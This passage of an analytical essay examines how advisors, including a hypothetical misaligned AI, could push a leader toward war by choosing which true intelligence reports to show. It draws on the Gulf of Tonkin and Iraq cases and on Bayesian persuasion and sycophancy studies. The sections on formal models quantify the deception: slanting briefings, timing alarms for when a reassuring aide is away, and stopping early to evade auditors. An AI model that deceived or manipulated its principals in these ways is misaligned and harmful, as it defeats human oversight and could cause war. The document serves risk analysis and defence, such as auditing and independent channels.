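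The omissions that made Hanyok's study famous came mostly after this decision. He counted 59 signals reports that bore on the supposed attack. A chronology that the NSA completed in October 1964 used only the six that could suggest hostile intent. It left out the reports about towing and the messages telling boats to avoid the Americans. Summaries issued in the days after the strikes also took fragments out of context. In one, an instruction about what a boat should do *when* it met the enemy became a statement that "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo boat squadron.

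The NSA staff had plenty of feedback. On 6 August an official told them that McNamara found their latest summary insufficient for his purposes, and the agency urgently asked the *Maddox* for any intercept that would prove an attack, but not for evidence against one. Ray Cline, then a senior CIA official, recalled that everyone knew Johnson disliked uncertainty. Cline and others at the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon doubted that the attack had happened, some almost from the beginning, but they kept quiet.

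Hanyok thinks that the staff deliberately skewed the later reports because they believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it. He does not conclude that they were giving Johnson what he wanted. The participants insisted that nobody had pressed them, and he found no document setting out a plan. The History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok* reproduces a press report that gave another motive, which was to cover up their own mistakes. Forty years later, a historian with access to the classified files could show what the staff had left out, but could not be certain why.

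The NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), a rebuttal by Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy and records, accepts that there was no attack but denies that anyone withheld or skewed the intelligence. Giles argues that the individual reports went to the CIA, the Pentagon and other recipients as they came in, and that the October chronology was an internal history for a handful of readers. He adds that the doubt over "comrades" and "ships" reached Johnson. Hanyok replied with a memorandum showing that the chronology came from a joint review with the Defense Intelligence Agency. He also pointed out that, by Johnson's account, the experts had told the president that "two comrades" could mean two boats, a misreading of the Vietnamese.

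Giles is right that a chronology finished in October cannot have caused air strikes in August. But even if every report did go out, a leader who reads only a summary that omits some of them is still misled, so the dispute matters less for an AI advisor than it seems. The chronology was also the source of the signals evidence that senators received when they investigated in 1968 and again in 1975.

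It is hard to say how much the intelligence influenced the decision. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts, although he was defending himself at the time. A rough comparison is the incident of 18 September 1964, when two other American destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts in the same waters. The military prepared another retaliatory strike, but this time the intercepts suggested that the North Vietnamese were on the defensive, and the NSA corrected a field station that had warned of a further attack. Johnson did not retaliate. Better intelligence may have held him back, or he may no longer have needed an incident because he already had his resolution, which he said covered everything.

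Doubts had begun within an hour of the shooting, and Johnson himself joked a few days later that the sailors had been firing at flying fish, but the resolution remained in force. Journalists and historians later disputed the official account in detail, but the NSA kept Hanyok's study secret after publishing it internally in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, senior NSA officials tried to block its release, partly because they feared comparisons with Iraq. The study came out in 2005 after the *New York Times* took up the story, and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) describes nearly 200 documents that the agency released in 2005 and 2006.

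### The president's daily brief before the Iraq war

The President's Daily Brief, a set of short, highly classified articles that American intelligence agencies prepare for the president, is the closest real counterpart to the AI summary in the first section. President George W. Bush was convinced that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and gave them as a main reason for invading Iraq in March 2003. American forces found no stockpiles. Bush then appointed a commission led by Laurence Silberman, an appeals court judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to investigate the intelligence.

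The commission, which reported in March 2005, had seen only some of the briefs on Iraq, but it found that they had the same faults as other intelligence reports, in a worse form. Headlines were sometimes more alarming than the articles, and writers often left out their uncertainty. The briefs used information from a known fabricator months after the agencies had received a notice about him. Writers also attributed claims to several sources when the claims relied almost entirely on one. According to UPI (2005), the commission thought that constant repetition had given an impression of "many corroborating reports, when in fact there were very few sources".

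The president was hearing much the same story from different places, but all of it came from a few informants. This repetition had the same effect as counting one busy week as twenty warnings. It also got round Jones's Lemma, the rule that more channels make deception harder, because the extra channels only repeated what those informants had said.

In some articles, the writers also dismissed information that contradicted the prevailing view as an Iraqi cover story or deliberate deception, without giving reasons. Heuer warned that analysts see deception too readily, and here their suspicion of the enemy helped protect their own mistake from correction. A misaligned advisor could exploit the same suspicion in a leader who fears a first strike, by presenting every reassuring sign as proof that the rival is hiding something.

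The commission's most useful finding for the AI case is that readers influenced what the brief covered. When a senior official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually came back as another article in the same format. One person's keen interest could therefore produce a stream of articles, and other readers could take the volume as a sign that the subject was important. The staff who compiled the brief also tended to return to whatever had caught the president's interest last time. Robb said in an interview that senior officials read the brief only to find out what was going to drive the president's schedule that day. Through the brief, the president's curiosity therefore also influenced what everyone around him prepared for.

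All of this could happen even if every article were accurate. Suppose a president reads one article on Iraq and one on North Korea, and asks three questions about Iraq. The next few briefs might contain four articles on Iraq and one on North Korea, although nothing has changed in either country. An AI advisor that answers a leader's questions immediately would complete this loop in minutes rather than days, and could do so without other officials seeing how often the subject came up.

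Leaders also had other sources of information. The agencies produced a 90-page estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002, which included dissenting views, and United Nations inspectors were in the country from November. But the estimate was also wrong, partly because it used much of the same evidence, and its length encouraged busy people to read only the summary. Some policymakers told the commission that answers to their questions had taken weeks because analysts did not want to admit that they disagreed. The inspectors had independent evidence and had found no stockpiles before the invasion, but anyone already certain that Iraq was hiding weapons could take this as a sign that it hid them well.

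The commission reported no case of political pressure changing an analyst's judgement, but it was not an ideal body to settle the question. According to the AFIO (2014) study of its work, critics had wanted Congress to set up the inquiry, with the power to compel evidence, so that it would be independent of the president. Its mandate also did not cover what policymakers had done with the intelligence. Its findings are therefore much better evidence of what was wrong with the briefs than of whether they changed Bush's mind, and a president who was already convinced may have needed them as little as McClellan needed Magruder's deception.

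The distortion came to light sooner than the one about Tonkin because the invading army could search the country. A government that launched a nuclear first strike could search the ruins for proof that the enemy had been about to attack, but finding none would mean little after so much destruction, and the advisor could go on insisting that the threat had been real.

### Distortion without a plotter

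Nobody in these three cases seems to have set out to push a leader toward war. KGB officers gave headquarters the signs it had asked for, NSA staff defended a mistake that most of them apparently believed, and the writers of the daily brief followed their readers' interest. This makes the cases stronger evidence that a leader's fears are easy to feed. If ordinary ambition, fatigue and politeness are enough to feed them, a misaligned advisor would not have to build a deception from nothing. It could wait for the leader to ask about a threat and answer a little more fully than it would about anything else.

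These cases, however, provide little evidence about steering. In each, the fear began with the leader and the officials amplified it, like the sycophantic advisor in the first section. None of them got a leader to make a decision he had been resisting.

The risks of acting were also very different. Johnson and Bush both used force, but against countries that could not strike back at the United States with nuclear weapons, so by the earlier arithmetic modest evidence could be enough for them to act. The Soviet leaders faced an enemy that could have destroyed their country, and they did not attack. Three notorious cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that alarm from inside government leads to war more readily when leaders expect the war to do their own country little harm.

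In all three cases, somebody close to the evidence had doubts early on. KGB officers disbelieved their own reports, some NSA analysts were unsure of the crucial translation, and the agencies had received a warning about the fabricator. Tonkin is the only case where we know that serious doubts reached the top before the order, and a single document was enough to override them. Distortions by insiders may therefore be hard to stop even when they are easy to recognise.

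An AI advisor could remove some of these doubters. The same system might pick the intercepts, translate them and write the summary, work that would otherwise pass through dozens of people. Fewer people could then spot a discrepancy, pass documents to a foreign service as Gordievsky did, or tell a historian decades later what they had thought at the time. However, the government could keep a complete record of what the system received and wrote. Hanyok's record was incomplete, because the original Vietnamese text behind the crucial translation is missing from the NSA's archives. If somebody checked an AI's briefings against a complete record and found that it had used six reports out of 59, all pointing the same way, the slant would be obvious, but the record might not show whether the system had been mistaken, eager to please or pursuing an aim of its own.

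## Formal models of an advisor who chooses what the leader sees

The NSA's October 1964 chronology used only six of the 59 signals reports on the supposed second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. Nobody can measure how much that choice misled the senators who later relied on the chronology. Modellers can measure the effect of such a choice in a mathematical model, because they decide what is true, what the advisor shows and how the leader reasons. But the leader in the model is imaginary and usually reasons better than any real one.

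### How evidence should change a belief

Most of these models use Bayes' rule, which also lay behind the first section's arithmetic about first strikes. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The invented leader puts the chance of an enemy attack at 20%, which is odds of 1:4. Suppose 60% of intelligence reports are alarming when an attack is coming and 40% are alarming when none is. One alarming report multiplies the leader's odds by 60/40, or 1.5, and raises the estimate to 27%. One reassuring report multiplies them by 40/60 and lowers the estimate to 14%.

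With many reports, the calculation is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because the effects of the reports add instead of multiplying. A probability of 20% corresponds to log-odds of −1.39, 50% to 0, and 90% to 2.20. With the numbers above, each alarming report adds 0.405 to the log-odds and each reassuring report subtracts 0.405.

The ratio of 1.5 is correct only if the report reached the leader by chance. If an advisor picked it because it was alarming, it is weaker evidence of an attack, and a leader who still multiplies by 1.5 is making a mistake known as selection neglect.

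### Evidence drawn from the leader's own belief

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used Bayes' rule to show how a chatbot could make people more certain without making them more likely to be right. In their model, a user who is unsure which of several hypotheses is true states one of them, choosing each with a probability equal to the user's belief in it. An impartial chatbot ignores the statement and passes on evidence from the world. A sycophantic chatbot produces the kind of evidence one would expect if the stated hypothesis were true. The user cannot tell the two chatbots apart and treats all the evidence as real.

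The leader who puts the chance of an attack at 20% would say "an attack is coming" one time in five and "no attack is coming" four times in five. The sycophantic chatbot would then produce an alarming report with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. The leader's estimate rises to 27.3% after an alarming report and falls to 14.3% after a reassuring one. The average is 0.44 × 27.3% + 0.56 × 14.3% = 20%, the same as the original estimate.

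This is true in general because two terms cancel. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability of evidence d if h is true. Under Bayes' rule, the user's new belief in h after seeing d is p(d|h) × p(h) divided by p(d), the total probability of d across all the hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot produces d with probability p(d), so p(d) cancels when we average the new belief over everything the chatbot might produce. This leaves p(d|h) × p(h) summed over all possible evidence, which equals p(h) because the probabilities p(d|h) sum to 1.

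This calculation does not depend on what the rival is really doing. If the reports came from an impartial source instead and no attack was coming, 40% of them would be alarming and the average estimate would fall to 19.5%, a small first step toward the truth.

Individual users still become more certain. Batista and Griffiths show that, with enough evidence, belief settles on whichever hypothesis best predicts that evidence. That hypothesis is the truth when the evidence comes from the world, but it is the user's own idea when a chatbot keeps generating the evidence from that idea. If a leader who starts out thinking an attack is 20% likely states a fresh opinion before every report, there is a 20% chance that the leader ends up nearly certain of an attack and an 80% chance that the leader ends up nearly certain of peace, whatever the rival intends. In this model, a flatterer's chance of convincing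 a leader that an attack is coming equals the probability the leader gave it at the start. The next section covers Batista and Griffiths's experiment on people.

### A chatbot that validates but wants nothing

An advisor that briefs a leader from real intelligence would take a large risk by inventing reports. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, compared invention with selection. They wanted to explain why some people come out of long chatbot conversations dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs. Each round of their simulated conversation has four steps:

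1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each answer with a probability equal to the user's current belief in it.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence.
3. The bot mentions one piece. With probability π, which measures how sycophantic it is, it gives whatever response will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it truthfully.
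4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% confident in the true answer. Each piece of evidence points to the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. A conversation lasts 100 rounds, and the researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

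In some versions of the model, the bot can invent evidence, and in others it can only select from true evidence. The user also varies. A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial. An informed user knows that it may be sycophantic and tries to work out both how sycophantic it is and the answer to the question.

| Bot | User | How often users spiralled |
|---|---|---|
| Can invent evidence | Naive | Almost never with an impartial bot, rising to 50% with a bot that is always sycophantic |
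| Tells only the truth | Naive | Less often, but still clearly more than with an impartial bot once π reaches 0.1 |
| Can invent evidence | Informed | Much less often, but still more than with an impartial bot when π is 0.1 to 0.5; less often again from about 0.6, because the user catches on |
| Tells only the truth | Informed | Less often than naive users, but more than with an impartial bot once π reaches 0.2 |

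The figure in the first row is 50% because a bot that always invents support gives the user no information about the world, so the outcome depends on which opinion the user states first. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up evidence at random, to check that flattery mattered as well as invention. Naive users spiralled less often with the random bot than with the sycophantic one at every level above zero.

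The last row matters most for a briefing system. Against informed users, the truthful bot was more effective than the one that could lie. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than false claims. They also describe some of the remaining effects as small increases over the impartial bot. A small increase can harm many people when a billion use a chatbot, but an advisor trying to deceive a single leader would probably fail with so small an increase.

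This bot is not a misaligned advisor, because it has no preferred answer for the user to reach. Chandra and colleagues point out that any delusion emerges from the conversation and was never the bot's aim. This difference greatly affects a moderately worried leader. Suppose no attack is coming and the bot is truthful and always sycophantic. When the leader voices fear, the bot has an alarming report to show 64% of the time, because both reports are reassuring only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). When the leader voices confidence, the bot has to show an alarming report only if both are alarming, which happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

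A naive leader whose estimate is 20% would therefore see alarming reports from the flatterer about 26% of the time, compared with 40% from an impartial advisor, and would calm down faster. The flatterer increases the leader's fear only when the leader's estimate is already above about 71%. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) also describes a critical threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies the user's starting view, with two stable opinions where a user can settle.

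A leader who asks only about threats may remove this protection. If every question expresses fear, the truthful flatterer will show an alarming report whenever it has one, just as an advisor trying to start a war would. KGB headquarters similarly asked its officers only for signs of an attack.

### Persuading a leader who knows the game

Even an informed user can be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this result to Bayesian persuasion, a standard model in economics in which one person chooses what information another will receive. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She always acquits if she has no evidence, and convicts 30% of the time if an investigation always reveals the truth.

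The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants when only 30% are guilty, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

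A reasoner who knows how someone produced the evidence will on average end up with the belief she started with, so the prosecutor can make the judge more suspicious in some cases only by making her less suspicious in others. He still gains because she was going to acquit anyway, so he loses nothing if she becomes more certain of innocence. An advisor pushing for war would have the same advantage with a leader who is already inclined to wait.

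The leader in the first section put the chance of attack at 20% and would strike once it reached 80%. An advisor using the prosecutor's method could bring this leader to 80% in at most 0.2/0.8 = 25% of all cases, and in at most one in 16 of the cases where no attack was coming. More briefings cannot raise this limit as long as the leader knows exactly how the advisor chooses what to show. But if the advisor has convinced the leader that the rival could hardly hit back, lowering the threshold to 30%, the limit rises to 67% of all cases and 58% of those with no attack coming. The limit also rises with the leader's initial fear. A leader who starts at 50% and needs 80% could be led to strike in up to a quarter of the cases with no attack coming.

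The prosecutor must report whatever his investigation finds, but an AI advisor that selects items from a pile has no such obligation. A leader who knows this should be more sceptical of the advisor than the judge is of the prosecutor. However, *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026) finds that a sender who wants the same action whatever the truth is can sometimes do as well as the prosecutor without that obligation. In its model, the receiver tracks how often each message arrives, and the sender never learns what the receiver does. A leader who counted the alarms would limit how many the advisor could send but would not remove its advantage. But the result depends on many repeated decisions, and a leader decides on a first strike at most once or twice.

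### An advisor that wants a war

In the models so far, the advisor is either a flatterer without a goal or a schemer whom the target understands. In the first section's case, the advisor has a goal and the leader trusts it. The numbers already given are enough to work out that case. Each round brings two reports, each alarming with probability 0.6 if an attack is coming and 0.4 if not. In this example, no attack is coming. The advisor shows the leader one of the two reports, choosing an alarming one whenever there is one, and never invents anything.

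Alarming reports then make up 64% of what the leader sees, although they are only 40% of what arrives. A leader who thinks the advisor picks at random adds 0.405 to the log-odds for each alarming report and subtracts 0.405 for each reassuring one. The average change per round is 0.64 × 0.405 − 0.36 × 0.405, or about 0.114. The leader's belief therefore takes about 32 rounds to go from 20% to 90%, a rise of 3.58 in log-odds, and about 19 rounds to go from 50% to 90%.

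| Situation, with no attack coming | Average change in log-odds per round | Rounds to go from 20% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial advisor | −0.081 | Leader moves toward the truth |
| Slanting advisor, trusting leader | +0.114 | About 32 |
| The same, plus a second channel that repeats the advisor's item | +0.227 | About 16 |
| The same, plus one impartial report from elsewhere | +0.032 | About 110 |
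| The same, plus two impartial reports from elsewhere | −0.049 | Leader moves toward the truth |
| Slanting advisor, leader who knows the rule | −0.118 | Leader moves toward the truth |

These figures are approximations based on average drift, and individual leaders would vary widely around them. After 32 rounds, the range within one standard deviation of the average is about 50% to about 99%. But a trusting leader will eventually reach any level of fear if the briefings go on long enough, because the drift never changes direction. This advisor has no tipping point at 71% and frightens a calm leader at the same rate as a nervous one.

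The closest published model is in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), which grew out of the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. Simulated scientists compare an old option with a new one that is in fact better. A propagandist sees all their results and passes on to policy makers only those that by chance favour the old option. The policy makers also hear directly from some of the scientists, and they update by Bayes' rule. Although every result is genuine, under many settings the policy makers became nearly certain that the old option was better, while the scientists became convinced that the new one was. Without the propagandist, the policy makers usually ended up close to the truth.

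Weatherall and colleagues found that an industry propagandist often did better by selectively sharing other people's results than by funding its own studies and publishing only the favourable ones. They also argue that fraud is unnecessary and riskier. But the policy makers in their model all started out leaning toward the old option, so the propagandist was always confirming an existing belief. The model therefore cannot show how much harder it would be to win over people who started out leaning the other way.

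### How much a fearful leader helps

In the worked example, a leader who begins at 1% needs about 60 rounds to reach 90%, compared with 32 for one who begins at 20%. The more fearful leader needs fewer rounds only because they start closer to 90%, since an alarming report adds the same 0.405 to the log-odds at any starting point. A perfect reasoner follows Magruder's principle only in this sense. Heuer's evidence that people explain away whatever contradicts their beliefs would add a second effect, which these calculations leave out.

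The leader's threshold for action matters at least as much. The trusting leader reaches 80% after about 24 rounds, but 30% after about five. A threshold of 30% is dangerous even without a plotter. If an impartial advisor reports at random and no attack is coming, a leader who starts at 20% will still pass 30% at some point in about 44% of cases, through a chance run of alarming reports. The leader will pass 80% in about 6% of cases.

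A deceiver's choice of lie can also depend on what the target already believes. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models an AI that knows the right answer to a question and mainly wants a human to accept whatever answer it gives. The human doesn't account for the AI selecting which arguments to present, so every argument raises the score of the answer it supports. If the true answer starts too far behind for the available arguments to close the gap, the AI does better by backing the answer the human already finds most likely, much as a sycophant would. If the AI also prefers the human to be wrong and has many rounds, it can use all of them to strengthen a false answer that was plausible from the start.

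### How much trust the deception needs

A leader who knows the advisor's rule draws different conclusions from the same briefings than one who doesn't. The advisor would show an alarming report 84% of the time if an attack were coming and 64% of the time if not, so an alarming report multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.31. The advisor shows a reassuring report only when it has nothing else, which happens 16% of the time before an attack and 36% of the time otherwise. A reassuring report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.44, a larger effect than it would have from an honest advisor. If no attack is coming, the leader's log odds fall by an average of 0.118 per briefing, compared with 0.081 under an impartial advisor, because a leader who knows the rule can learn something about both reports from seeing one.

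Real leaders would be somewhere in between. The next table shows a leader's estimate of the chance of attack after 32 rounds in which 64% of the reports were alarming. The leader starts by putting that chance at 20%, and also gives some probability to the advisor being slanted in exactly this way.

| Initial suspicion that the advisor is slanted | Estimated chance of attack after 32 rounds |
|---|---|
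| 0% | 90% |
| 5% | 75% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | Under 1% |

A little suspicion of the advisor does not help much, but a fair amount blocks the deception. A leader who thinks the advisor is as likely to be deceptive as honest ends up about as worried as he was at the start. That would protect against a manufactured war, but if the advisor were honest and an attack were coming, the leader would be slow to believe the warning.

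The contents of the briefings hardly distinguish the two explanations, so any suspicion has to come from other evidence. An impartial advisor would show alarming reports 60% of the time before a real attack, and the slanting advisor shows them 64% of the time when nothing is happening. On average, it would take about 820 rounds, or more than two years of daily briefings, for the evidence to favour the true explanation by 16 to 1. This may partly explain why informed users found it so hard to see through Chandra and colleagues' truthful bot. An auditor who could also read the reports that the advisor left out would notice the slanting much sooner.

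The advisor's power also grows with the number of reports it can choose from. With ten reports a round instead of two, it would have at least one alarming report 99.4% of the time even with no attack coming. It could then raise a trusting leader's estimate of the chance of attack from 20% to 90% in about nine rounds, almost as fast as if it invented an alarming report every day. Intelligence services collect far more than ten reports a day, so a rule against fabrication would do little to protect a leader who saw only what the advisor selected. A leader who knew how the advisor selected reports would not be fooled in this case, but would learn almost nothing from the briefings.

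### What other channels can do

In the worked example, one impartial report a round from elsewhere cuts the drift by more than two thirds, and two reverse it. Offsetting the advisor with ten reports to choose from would take about five impartial reports a round. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that policy makers who listened to more scientists were harder to deceive. These results support Jones's Lemma, but they depend on the extra reports being independent. If a defence minister repeats the main item from the same briefing, and the leader counts this as a second source, the deception takes half as long. The constant repetition in the president's daily brief before the Iraq war gave a similar false impression of corroboration.

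The passing of time can work as an impartial channel. Suppose a rival preparing an imminent attack has a 10% chance of launching it on any given day. A quiet day is then 0.9 times as likely if the attack is coming as if it is not, which lowers the log-odds of an attack by 0.105 and cancels nearly all of the advisor's 0.114. Fortitude South had a time limit for the same reason, and only a vaguer warning would avoid this problem.

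An advisor that anticipates the leader's other source of advice can do better. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor with its own target, whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The client averages his prior estimate and the advice he receives, weighted by how much he trusts each. The advisor knows these weights and can predict the assistant's recommendation, but does not know whether the client will consult the assistant. Its best policy is to exaggerate in the opposite direction from the assistant's recommendation.

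In the nuclear case, the slanting AI would be the advisor, and the personal assistant could be any second source. Suppose the leader thinks the rival has moved 20 missile launchers out of their bases, a second source also reports 20, and the advisor wants the leader to believe 80. The leader gives equal weight to his own estimate and to each source he consults, and averages them. If he never consults the second source, the advisor can get its way by claiming 140, because the average of 20 and 140 is 80. If he always consults it, the advisor can claim 200, because the average of 20, 20 and 200 is also 80. A second opinion therefore gives no protection if the leader always seeks it and the advisor can predict what it will be.

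The advisor does worse when it cannot be sure whether the leader will consult the second source. If he does so half the time, the advisor's best single claim is about 158, which leaves him believing 89 when he has not consulted the source and 66 when he has. Liu and Sinchaisri call the remaining error the advisor's loss, and it is greatest when the chance of consultation is intermediate. But both 66 and 89 are far above 20, so the advisor's loss does not make the leader safe. The advisor loses more if it also cannot predict the second source, and this additional loss grows as the leader consults that source more often.

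In the model, this advisor, unlike the truthful one, can claim any number without the leader ever becoming suspicious. Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an advisor that is penalized for departing from some benchmark figure, and its best claim lies closer to the benchmark. An advisor that feared comparison with satellite photographs would face such a penalty. For the same reason, the worked example is probably a better guide to what two or more independent channels could do against an advisor that has to stay accurate.

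A leader could use another AI system as the second source, but competing AIs do not reliably produce the truth. In Sornwanee's debate model, several AIs choose an answer in turn and then argue for it. Each mainly wants the human to choose its answer, and slightly prefers the human to be wrong. If there are two possible answers and the truth is a little easier to argue for, the AIs all back the truth when their number is even and the wrong answer when it is odd. An even number can split equally, and the truth wins ties, so the AIs join that side, but an odd number always produces a majority, so their slight preference for error decides which answer they all back. The outcome of a real debate would hardly depend on whether there were four AIs or five, but the model illustrates the risk that an AI gains more by backing the answer likely to win than by showing that it is wrong.

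### What watching the leader adds

The advisor in the worked example deceives a trusting leader without ever seeing the leader's reaction, so this kind of deception does not require feedback. Feedback can still help the advisor learn what the leader believed at the start. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor does not know how likely the judge thinks guilt is, only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If the judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt seems to be at least 50%, that conviction rate is consistent with a starting belief anywhere from 20% to 70%. An outside deceiver who could see only a government's past decisions would be in much the same position. An advisor that answers the leader's questions every day could narrow the range quickly.

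An advisor can also learn from a leader's reactions about sources of information it cannot see. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) models a sender whose receiver has an outside source of information. The sender can neither observe nor control that source, and after each round it sees only what the receiver did, but the pattern of actions still reflects what the receiver has heard elsewhere. If a leader raises the alert after some alarming briefings but ignores others that are just as strong, the advisor may infer that somebody else was reassuring him when he ignored them, and save its next alarm for a week when that person is away. In the model, the outside source behaves the same way throughout, whereas a real leader may start calling a different ally.

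There is some evidence that users and chatbots influence each other in real conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses logs of conversations in which many users developed delusions. A statistical model in which the user and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. But these conversations were unusual, and a good fit does not show that any chatbot was watching for reactions it could exploit.

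Feedback would help the advisor most by showing it when to stop. Without feedback, it might keep slanting its briefings for 32 rounds or more to be reasonably sure of success. An advisor that saw the leader preparing to act at 30% could stop after about five rounds, or continue for a few more if chance had produced too many reassuring days, and then report impartially for the rest of the year. An auditor would have much more trouble finding five slanted briefings among several hundred honest ones, so watching the leader may help the advisor hide the deception more than it helps the deception succeed.

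## Experiments on people who receive selective or agreeable advice

The trusting leader in the worked example assumes that reports reach the briefing by chance, and so becomes 90% sure of an attack that is not coming. The example cannot show whether real people are that trusting. Heuer thought they largely were, based on laboratory psychology, mostly from the 1960s and 1970s, in which people overlooked gaps in the evidence and kept beliefs after losing the reasons for them. Some results from more recent experiments with chatbots as advisors do not fit his account.

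### The psychology Heuer relied on

In an experiment that Fischhoff and colleagues published in 1978, even experts overlooked gaps in an incomplete fault tree, a diagram that branches out from a breakdown to its possible causes. Heuer concluded that a deceiver risks less by leaving something out than by getting something wrong. This favors an advisor that deceives by selecting from true reports.

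People also tend to treat a doubtful source as either reliable or worthless. In the experiments that Heuer cites, people given a report that is 80% likely to be accurate tend either to reject it and ignore it altogether, or to accept it and forget the 20% chance that it is wrong. In the worked example, a leader who began with a 20% suspicion of the advisor reached an estimate of 45% after 32 slanted briefings. A leader who decided that the advisor was probably sound, and then forgot the doubt, would reach 90%, as the trusting leader did.

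In the suicide-note experiment (Ross and colleagues, 1975), the false impressions also survived among people who had only watched. Removing a misaligned advisor might therefore do little to correct the beliefs of officials who sat in on its briefings. Heuer suggests that people who hear news start working out its causes, and that those causes still seem plausible after the news turns out to be false. A leader who has spent a month thinking about why the rival would want to attack will still have those reasons in mind when the briefings stop.

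Heuer also reports that extra information generally made people much more confident in their judgements but no more accurate, because they read it as support for what they already thought. If this holds, a government that responded to doubts about an AI advisor by asking it for longer briefings would become more confident without judging any better.

Heuer repeated several such experiments with intelligence analysts and reported that they worked, but these were informal classroom demonstrations and he gave no figures. Newer research supports the point about gaps, even when people create the gaps themselves. A 2025 study by Leung and Urminsky, cited by Batista and Griffiths, found that people searching online often type a narrow query, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and do not allow for the slant in the results.

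The evidence on confidence is more mixed. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people trusted opinions that agreed, even when those opinions merely repeated one another. The president's daily brief encouraged the same mistake before the Iraq war. But in one large recent experiment, described below, talking to a chatbot made people more certain and more accurate.

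### True examples that fit the guess

The experiment closest to selective disclosure uses a number puzzle that Wason devised in 1960. He showed people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind it by proposing sequences of their own. Most people guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed sequences such as 8-10-12. The rule was that the numbers increased, so every such sequence fitted and seemed to prove them right.

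Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even" and had a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supply the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 online participants saw a sequence, said what they thought the rule was and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the next sequence.

| How the chatbot chose | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
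|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sequences that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A further group had a chatbot with instructions to be enthusiastic and make them feel intelligent, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

The chatbot that fitted its sequences to people's guesses could mislead them without lying. If a participant guessed "goes up by two", the sequence 8-10-12 was a true example of the real rule but could not show that the guess was wrong. A misaligned advisor could select intelligence reports in the same way. People did about as badly with the chatbot that had no instructions, so an ordinary system may select evidence this way without anybody intending it.

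The difference in discovery rate between sequences that fitted the guess and sequences that broke it could easily be chance. The difference between random sequences and the chatbot's own choices is much too large to be chance. But about 16% of participants given random sequences dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of those whose chatbot kept agreeing with them. If all the missing participants had failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would be about 25%, still far above the others. The dropouts may matter more because people seem to put up with an agreeable advisor for longer, and a leader can also stop reading briefings.

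The confidence figures are a better guide to Magruder's principle. Most of the difference came from the random examples, which sharply lowered people's confidence, while agreeable ones raised it by less than ten points. The agreeable chatbot mainly protected people's beliefs from evidence that would have weakened them. Magruder only needed McClellan to keep a belief he already held, but an advisor trying to raise a leader's confidence from 20% to 80% would have to do more.

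The participants also had no reason to care about the rule. They earned $1.10 each, and half of them finished in under five and a half minutes. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that deep-seated beliefs might be harder to shift, or might be affected more strongly.

### Flattery that moderated people's choices

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 1,510 American adults on thirty kinds of decision that social scientists often study. Some had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others were a matter of taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each participant faced ten decisions and began each by saying which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot for up to four minutes, or after talking to the same chatbot when it was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

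Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the points it raised favoured the participant's leaning, and it tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all thirty tasks. Yet people who talked to it made more moderate choices than people who decided alone. Without a chat, the choices of people with opposite leanings ended up about one standard deviation apart. The chat reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would grow.

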